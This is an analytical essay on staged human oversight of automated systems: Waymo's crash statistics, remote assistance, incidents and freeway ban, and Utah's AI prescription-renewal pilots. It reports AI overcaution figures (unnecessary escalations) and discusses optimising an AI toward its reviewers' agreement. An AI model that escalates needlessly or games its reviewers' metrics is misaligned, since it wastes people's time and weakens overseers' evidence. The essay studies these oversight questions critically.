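With enough driverless miles, Waymo could compare its real crashes with those of human drivers. Researchers calculate the company's rate of crashes per driverless mile at a given level of severity and compare it with the human rate in the same places. They have to adjust for road type and for minor crashes that people never report. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the main studies, including one by Di Lillo and colleagues that used liability insurance claims instead of crash reports.

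| Source of the comparison | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with any injury |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, February 2026 | 127 million | 90% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |

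Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles in 2025 and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

Waymo produced much of this evidence and chose many of the benchmarks. The insurance study is a useful check because claims don't depend on which crashes the police record. Even compared with recent human-driven cars that have automatic braking and similar aids, it found that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they have driven, but it doesn't automatically extend to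 new kinds of road. For example, Waymo drove the 56.7 million miles before it offered freeway rides to the public.

The data are much weaker evidence about deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year in a little over three trillion miles of driving, or roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the human rate, that distance would bring 2.4 deaths on average, with about a 9% chance of none. So even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, the result would not have met the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

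Driving about 250 million miles without a death would be convincing evidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At four million miles a week, Waymo should have passed that distance around May 2026. But the count has to include deaths in crashes that other drivers caused, because the human rate does. If Waymo's true death rate were half the human rate, it would need about 1.7 billion miles, or about eight years at that pace, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The national human rate also includes fast rural roads, so the right benchmark for city streets is probably lower, which would increase the miles needed.

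Crash totals without mileage are even less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California that year, but Waymo also ran most of the service. In Los Angeles, its accidents tripled in a year as it added cars, while a newspaper's analysis of federal data found its crashes per million miles were falling (Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026)).

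### Remote assistance

Remote assistance is the industry's version of selective escalation. A person looks at the car's camera footage and answers a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggests a path around an obstacle, but the car still does the driving. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that its agents don't watch particular cars. Each request goes to an available agent, who usually answers within seconds, and the car may reject the answer. The company says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies.

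Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. At 400,000 rides a week, that comes to less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride. Roughly half the agents work in the Philippines. This is much cheaper than employing drivers, but it depends on the cars not all needing help at once.

Outsiders can't tell how much help the cars need. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo told the senator that the number of requests was not material to judging its system, since its cars often request help when they could proceed without it. That is a fair objection to using requests as a measure of driving skill, but a regulator would still need the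 number to judge whether 70 remote staff are enough.

Three well-documented failures all began with a car that had stopped and then had to decide whether to move.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software misread the impact as a side collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such a crash, so the car pulled over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

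The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's position wrong. Without those mistakes, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*).

Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, and after most minor collisions it is, since a car left in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the fallback relied on the same perception system that had just failed, and it ran automatically, so no person looked at the camera images before the car moved. A hard stop outside the driving software could have kept the car in place after any contact with a person until a remote agent had checked. It would also have left more cars stationary after harmless bumps. Cruise changed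 its software that November so that a car would stay put after a collision like this one.

Cruise's dealings with regulators did as much to end its business as the crash. At meetings the next day, its staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The firm interviewed 88 people and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions (Smith, 2024). California withdrew Cruise's permission to operate without drivers, the company paused driverless service everywhere, its chief executive resigned, and the business never recovered.

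The incident also shows why an operator's reports are a weak safeguard on their own. A regulator can stop a dangerous car only if it learns what the car did, and in this case the company with the most to lose controlled the video.

### Stopping for school buses, then driving on

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop for such buses and then set off again while children could still be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why. The software included a rule against holding up "priority vehicles", among them public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified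 a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

Keeping out of the way is a reasonable proxy for driving considerately around a city bus, but cars near a school bus that is loading children need to stay where they are. As with Knight's Power Peg, an old function became dangerous when engineers changed something around it, and pre-release tests missed the combination.

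Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the broad release. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first case. It then recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, a formal step because it had already updated them all. It linked 12 police citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

On 20 November the Austin school district proposed a temporary limit on exposure. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during school pick-up and drop-off hours until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. The district said Waymo refused (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)). Waymo would have lost a few hours of business on school days in one city. It pointed to its overall safety record and later said that its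 cars handled school buses better than humans did. Human drivers in Austin had been illegally passing stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year, but they drive far more than Waymo's cars, and nobody has published how many stopped buses each group meets.

The violations continued after the fix. One on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent remote assistance a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

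The escalation rule had worked, since the car was unsure and sent the right question to an agent. The agent answered wrongly, and the car gave the answer too much weight. If the car had put the chance of an active school bus at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, a "No" would still leave about a 16% probability that children are boarding (0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98)), which is far too high to drive on. Waymo hasn't published the car's real estimate, but the calculation shows that an agent's answer should adjust the system's estimate instead of replacing it. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets the car move. A "Yes" wouldn't need confirmation, because a mistaken one would only cause a short wait.

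On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Both statements may be correct, because the recall repaired one fault and Austin had already counted 19 violations by late November 2025, more than the 12 citations Waymo attributed to that fault.

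### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some cars first sent a remote agent a request to confirm that they could go, and waited for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. They were still in place after the fleet had grown to thousands of cars.

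Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that the first signals failed around noon and that its cars coped for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. After over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

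Waymo at first declined to say how many stoppages there had been, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It published the figure three weeks later.

The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed an answer, and all had fallen in the six hours before the suspension, the agents would have received about 19 requests a minute. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could answer 140 a minute. Either the requests came in a much sharper burst, or few agents were free, or each answer took far longer than usual. The mobile network may also have contributed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says it failed too, cutting the cars off from their base. Waymo's filing attributes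 the delays to the volume of requests.

Overloaded reviewers are a known weakness of escalation, and the problem is worse when many requests have the same cause. Cars normally need help for unrelated reasons, so a small pool of agents can serve a large fleet. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help with the same problem in the same hour. Their safe default was to wait, which works for one car but was the wrong response when hundreds did it at once. Some cars also blocked each other, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that such a jam is difficult to clear if the company treats every car as a separate case.

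The city's emergency management director testified that police had to help move the cars at at least four intersections, and that one of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo (Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*). At the same hearing, city officials said that more than 60 cars had to be moved by hand.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also notify all the cars in an area of a power cut, so that they cross without requesting a human check (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the check during the kind of event Waymo created it for, but the 7,000 successful crossings suggest that it was adding little.

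Outside experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wanted the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars would be safer with less human involvement and could have pulled over without a phone signal. Riggs has the better answer for this event, since giving each of the 829 cars its own agent would have taken 12 times as many agents as were on duty worldwide. Cummings's point still holds for emergencies in which the cars do need help. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

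The fix for power cuts did not prevent other problems. On 4 July 2026, stalled Waymo cars added to gridlock around San Francisco's fireworks, and the mayor asked the state to set standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026)).

### Opening the freeways and closing them again

Waymo began carrying the public on California's freeways in November 2025. In January 2026 the Public Utilities Commission asked whether a company that changes its operational design domain, for instance by adding freeways, should have to show another 30 days of road experience. Waymo opposed this in its filing, arguing that established operators already had that experience. By May it had withdrawn its cars from freeways after they drove into closed construction zones. A 30-day requirement would probably not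 have prevented these incidents, since the problem emerged about five months after freeway service began. But the episode weakens the argument that experience on city streets carries over to a new type of road.

Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states too (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban will last until the company shows that it has effectively corrected the problem.

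This was a much narrower intervention than the one that stopped Cruise. The DMV removed one type of road from the domain and left the city service running, where the safety record is good. It could do this because the state had approved the service by road type. The restriction still came late, after a pause, a recall and a failed fix, and construction workers were exposed to the risk in the meantime.

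Such limits make rides longer and possibly more expensive, and people outside the approved areas get no service. Supporters of faster expansion add that more dangerous human drivers cover the miles that driverless cars are kept from driving. The effect on deaths is still small. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, or about 208 million a year, and average human drivers would be involved in roughly 2.5 deaths over that distance. Holding back a service of that size for a year would therefore lead to two or three additional deaths, even if the cars never killed anyone, and a larger number of injuries. With a fleet a hundred times as large, the same delay could lead to about 250 deaths, but a faulty software release would also reach a hundred times as many cars.

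## Utah's AI prescription pilots: human review that shrinks in stages

Since January 2026, the telehealth company Doctronic has used an AI system in Utah to renew prescriptions, which normally requires a doctor or another licensed prescriber. Its contract with the state, written before the service began, reduces human review in stages, much as California's regulators let driverless cars onto more roads one permit at a time. Physicians first approve every renewal, then review renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and finally check only 5% to 10%. The main evidence for relaxing the review is how often Doctronic's own physicians agree with the AI, which is a proxy for patient safety.

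The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The legislature created the Office in 2024, and it can suspend specific rules for a company for a limited time to let the state test a product. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft".

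### What the AI may renew

A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of the drugs patients have received. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. The AI approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines and otherwise sends the case to a physician.

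Under the agreement, the AI can renew only drugs that a licensed prescriber has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't change a dose or start a treatment. Its list of 192 drugs includes statins, blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), but no controlled substances. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, though the agreement leaves that number to the accepted standard of care for each drug. Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection from the licensing rules.

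The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports that outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The Office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and cites hard stops against the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. Pharmacists provide a further check outside Doctronic's software. They receive every renewal labelled as AI-generated and can refer it to a physician.

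Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. The AI must escalate when it finds conflicting information (such as a more recent prescription at a different dose), when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or when a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement doesn't specify those thresholds, so a later version of the software could escalate fewer cases without breaching it. Most of the triggers depend on the patient's answers, and a patient who wants their pills today has a reason to hide a symptom such as dizziness if they think reporting it will mean waiting for an appointment.

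### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When they review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Press accounts differ on these numbers. Some count the first 250 reviews separately for each class of drug, but the agreement counts patients, whatever drugs they take. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, physicians must review every decision in that phase, and sampling starts in phase three. The signed text is clear on both points, though the Office's director can amend the plan in writing.

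Counting by patient makes phase one a much weaker test than counting by class would. The drug list has nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would have required 2,250 reviews before any renewal went out unchecked. Phase one instead covers 250 patients for 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 patients per drug. Five of those drugs are anticoagulants or related drugs that stop blood from clotting. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be renewing one of them. Real requests are not spread evenly, and some patients renew several drugs, but a rarely used drug could easily go unreviewed in phase one.

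The agreement requires Doctronic to report three measures in phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with the AI, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It sets no minimum for any of them. Read literally, it moves the 251st patient into phase two regardless of the results for the first 250. The approval rate is also an odd benchmark, because an AI that approved every request would score 100%.

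The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins. State officials can enforce this because the Office can add safeguards or cancel the agreement. But without a numerical threshold agreed in advance, they will have to decide what counts as safe enough after seeing the results, while the company waits to expand.

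Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service, or physicians had kept reviewing every renewal after reaching the number the agreement requires. The agreement runs for 12 months from the last signature, so it would have ended on 24 October 2026 unless the state extended it, which it can do once for up to a year.

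### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. A physician reviewed each renewal recommendation and agreed with 91%. In the remaining 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations. The table converts these figures into shares of all requests.

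| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 65.5% |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4.3% |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 2.2% |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 8.7% |

In the first physician's judgment alone, the AI chose correctly between renewing and escalating in about 85% of requests. It chose to renew when it should have escalated in 6.5%, and to escalate when it should have renewed in 8.7%.

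*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and gave only the 97% figure for the renewals. That figure is inflated because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A second physician who also checked the renewals that the first approved would have objected to some of them.

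The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many. In 6% of the AI's renewals, the first physician objected and the second approved. If the two physicians are interchangeable, the first would approve and the second would object in about another 6%. The approval rate is therefore 97% if either physician's approval is enough, 91% if one physician decides, and about 85% (91% minus 6%) if both have to approve. The estimate also assumes that knowing about the first physician's doubts did not sway the second.

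Normal disagreement between reviewers, which is Fierce Healthcare's explanation, can account for only part of the difference between 91% and 97%. If the first physicians' objections had been random, the second physicians would have approved about 91% of the questioned renewals, and the combined figure would have been 99%. They approved only about two-thirds, so the first physicians' doubts often reflected something about the case.

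The results give percentages but no number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If the results cover 250 requests, about 180 led to a recommendation to renew, and the 91% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

### What 250 patients can rule out

After 250 cases without a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1.2%, or one case in 83. The bound on dangerous renewals is looser because only requests that are renewed, not escalated, can produce one. Assuming one request per patient and a 72% renewal rate, phase one would contain 180 relevant cases, for a bound of one in 60. By the end of phase two there would be 900, for a bound of one in 300. Even if the test produced no dangerous renewals, a service handling 30,000 renewals a year could still issue as many as 100 dangerous ones annually.

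About three months into the pilot, the Office said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is weak evidence of the AI's safety, because a physician had authorised every prescription. The cases in which the AI and the physicians disagreed are better evidence. None of those reported was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk on a published scale, which is encouraging, although Doctronic did the rating itself.

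Phase two removes the physician's chance to stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. State officials say the review will happen soon after the prescription goes out, but the agreement sets no deadline. A prompt review could still stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but it would help less with a drug interaction that harms the patient on the first day.

In phase three, the agreement allows physicians to sample 5% or 10% of the AI's renewals. If the AI still renewed 72% of requests, between 65% and 68% of all requests would never reach a physician. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. Physicians would have to check about 3,000 renewals for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous one. By then, the service would have issued 30,000 renewals at the 10% rate, about 30 of them dangerous, or 60,000 at the 5% rate, about 60 of them dangerous.

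Physicians thought 31% of the escalations were unnecessary, but this is less of a problem than it may seem. Under the cost rule, if a bad renewal does ten times as much harm as a review costs, the AI should escalate whenever the chance of a bad renewal exceeds 10%. Just above that threshold, about nine in ten escalations would turn out to be unnecessary. In its data sheet, the Office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it.

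Doctronic has more reason to hurry, because every escalation takes a physician's time. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. If Doctronic turned every overcautious escalation into a renewal, the AI would renew about 81% of requests. Tuning the AI to its reviewers' verdicts would also make their agreement weaker evidence of safety, because the company would have optimised for it.

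### What agreement leaves out

The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose two in every 100 patients with routine answers have developed kidney disease that only a blood test would reveal. A physician who sees only those answers may well approve all 100 renewals, so agreement would be perfect even though two patients get a drug that could harm them. In the 9% of renewals where the first physician wanted more information, the reviewers noticed that something was missing. Counting a second physician's approval as agreement means treating the problem as resolved, although nobody has obtained the laboratory result.

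The reviewers also worked for the company. Doctronic writes in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that "one of our physicians" reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The company chooses, trains and pays these physicians, and it can expand only if they mostly agree with its product, which could influence even honest reviewers. They may also be prone to automation bias if they see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. They disagreed with it in 15% of requests, which suggests that they were not simply accepting whatever it proposed. A stronger test would have outside physicians decide before seeing the AI's recommendation and would include some cases with known errors.

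The patient's regular doctor might catch a bad renewal but may not know that the prescription was renewed. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber and leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. Doctronic does send the renewal to Surescripts, where doctors can find it if their record systems connect to the network.

When the pilot began, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* listed what the state would track, including safety outcomes, costs, and whether patients got their medicines on time and kept taking them. Three months in, the Office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. The decision to reduce human review will therefore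 be based mainly on agreement, before most of the outcomes are available.

This order is practical because a change in outcomes takes many more patients to detect than physicians' agreement takes to measure. If 2% of patients normally need emergency care for a problem with their medicines within three months, the state would have to follow about 3,800 patients with AI renewals and as many with ordinary ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%. Phases one and two together cover 1,250. Physicians' agreement can be measured after a few hundred cases, and a low rate would have been a good reason to stop, though a high rate can't establish that patients do as well as they would have with a doctor. The state could still have collected data on emergency visits and missed doses, starting with the first patient, so that it had some evidence on outcomes when deciding on phase two.

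### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The state's Medical Licensing Board, which advises Utah on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only once the system was running. In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The signatories argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

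The state refused the next day. Its officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating "safely at the standard of care", and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They said the board's role was advisory and that it should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. They also invited the board to review the pilot's agreement and escalation rates.

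The state had the better argument about phase one, because physicians were making the final decisions and a suspension would have stopped data collection without making patients much safer. But the board objected to renewals without a physician, which phases two and three permit, and the state's reply applies only to phase one. The data the state offered the board would not have settled the dispute either, since they measured agreement. State officials asked for advice after they had made the main decision, as Amsterdam's officials did with the Participation Council.

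According to Medical Economics (2026), the American Medical Association was also among the groups that urged caution at the launch and stressed that clinicians should remain central to prescribing decisions. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, asking it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Supporters reply that the present system also harms patients. The Office cites research linking about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to trouble getting prescriptions, such as running out of refills or being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals would address only some of those difficulties, so the number of deaths they could prevent is unknown. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of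 California, San Francisco, has called it a waste of doctors' time to make patients phone and wait for a statin refill. Doctronic reports that he would let AI renew his own prescription.

Wachter's example is persuasive for statins, but so is the board's objection for drugs that need close monitoring. Doctronic's list includes both kinds of drug, and the three phases apply to them in the same way.

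### Renewing without the medical record

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) addressed a more specific criticism in a memorandum on 6 May. Doctronic's AI has access to the Surescripts record and the patient's answers, but not to the medical record kept by the patient's doctor, which might show failing kidneys, a pregnancy, or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. The Office accepted that such information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for.

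It considered three options:

- **Require it.** Doctronic could renew a prescription only after retrieving the patient's record or holding a free video appointment.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would have to recommend retrieving the record or booking the appointment, and would note why any patient declined.
- **Change nothing.**

The Office chose encouragement over a strict requirement. It argued that many ordinary renewals also happen without the full record. Pharmacists can give emergency refills, telehealth doctors prescribe for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve requests from a queue. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate and may benefit most.

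These points are reasonable, but the Office's claim that the drug list had already removed most of the risk is weaker. The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposes checking test results for four drugs on the list. Doctronic should have current laboratory results on file before it renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all affect clotting, and a recent blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone. The Office also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list.

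For the three clotting drugs, the Office also proposed a set of questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations before each renewal. Any patient who answered "yes" to one would be referred to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and patients would see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that. These rules escalate cases according to the stakes instead of the AI's confidence, and they depend less on which questions the AI generates.

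The Office also argued that the pilot's data would be worth the remaining risk. But noting why patients refuse to share their records will not show whether their renewals were safe. To find out, the state could ask a random sample of patients to release their records after the renewal and have an outside physician look for anything that should have prevented it. The sample would miss people who have no record or refuse again, but it would test the AI on information that neither it nor Doctronic's reviewers had seen.

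The memorandum also addressed liability for mistakes. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed to delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. If the company could also avoid liability, neither it nor the physician would have much to lose from a bad decision. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a March commentary by Stanford health policy researcher Michelle Mello, had criticised the contract as unclear about the company's accountability.

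### What changed in October 2026

On 5 October the state announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments, August AI's system renews existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's AI drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems. Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI issues first prescriptions, so no earlier prescriber has examined the patient, but most of its other limits are tighter.

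Nolla's numbers in the comparison below come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), and the details of its first stage come from The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 192, at signing | 8, all applied to the skin |
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | At least 100 patients over four weeks |
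| Approval needed in that stage | One physician | Two physicians |
| Full review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, reviewed weekly |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Licensing board's part | None before launch | Met the company beforehand and chooses the physician who oversees the reviews |

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, put the second stage at about 500 patients, but that is probably the total for both stages.

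Nolla's stages involve fewer patients than Doctronic's but provide more evidence about each drug. By the time spot checks begin, physicians will have reviewed about 62 patients per drug, compared with six or seven for Doctronic. Nolla also requires two approvals, so either physician can block a prescription, whereas in Doctronic's results the second physician could clear a renewal that the first had questioned.

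The treatments are fairly safe, with redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects. The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems. Nolla must report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours. Its weekly check-ins with patients should also come closer to measuring outcomes than agreement does, since acne that fails to improve is easy to see and the company refers those patients to a clinician. A skin condition that the AI mistakes for acne would be harder to catch, and limiting prescriptions to mild creams does not prevent a delay in the right treatment.

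According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. A numerical pass mark would make such a claim testable. Suppose a contract required at least 95% agreement over the first 100 patients, allowing at most five disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would pass 79% of the time, compared with 18% for a system with a true rate of 92% and 6% for one with a true rate of 90%. This test would stop most clearly inferior systems, but it would also fail a good one about one time in five.

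A contract with a pass mark also has to define what counts as agreement. On its five-month figures, Doctronic would have missed a 95% mark if only the first physician's view counted, but met it if either physician's approval was enough. A company that could choose the definition after seeing its results would nearly always choose to accept either physician's approval.

August AI's pilot most closely resembles Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the pilot covers 30-, 60- or 90-day refills for stable adults who already take the drug, and excludes controlled substances and dose changes. The AI checks Surescripts and screens for interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. At first, licensed prescribers review refills before patients receive them; in subsequent phases, the review happens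 later.

HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness also need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Reaching a certain number of patients is therefore no longer enough, and regulators have to take responsibility for each reduction. If a contract also ranked drugs by risk, the state could relax review for a statin while physicians continued to approve every renewal of a riskier drug, which Doctronic's single count of patients does not allow.

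KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the pilots, and that the state has signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health to test AI tools and report their findings. The Office had already started an independent review of Doctronic's results and set up a working group with the licensing board. Outside evaluators remove the conflict of interest in having a company's own physicians judge its product. To learn whether patients are better or worse off, evaluators will need medical records and information about what happened after each prescription. The two health systems are better placed to supply both than a telehealth company because they treat patients in person.

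HealthDay reported that by November the state had dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list but continued the pilot. The American Medical Association still opposed AI that works alone. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI tools that practise medicine on their own should have to meet the same very high standards as people, and that he did not think they could.

Doctronic wants to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once its system has proved safe. Fadul would like Nolla to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Mello had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a product changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Results from 500 adults using acne cream would provide almost no evidence about teenagers or contraceptive pills, so each extension would need to start again with a physician approving every prescription.

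## Software agents with permission prompts and restricted access

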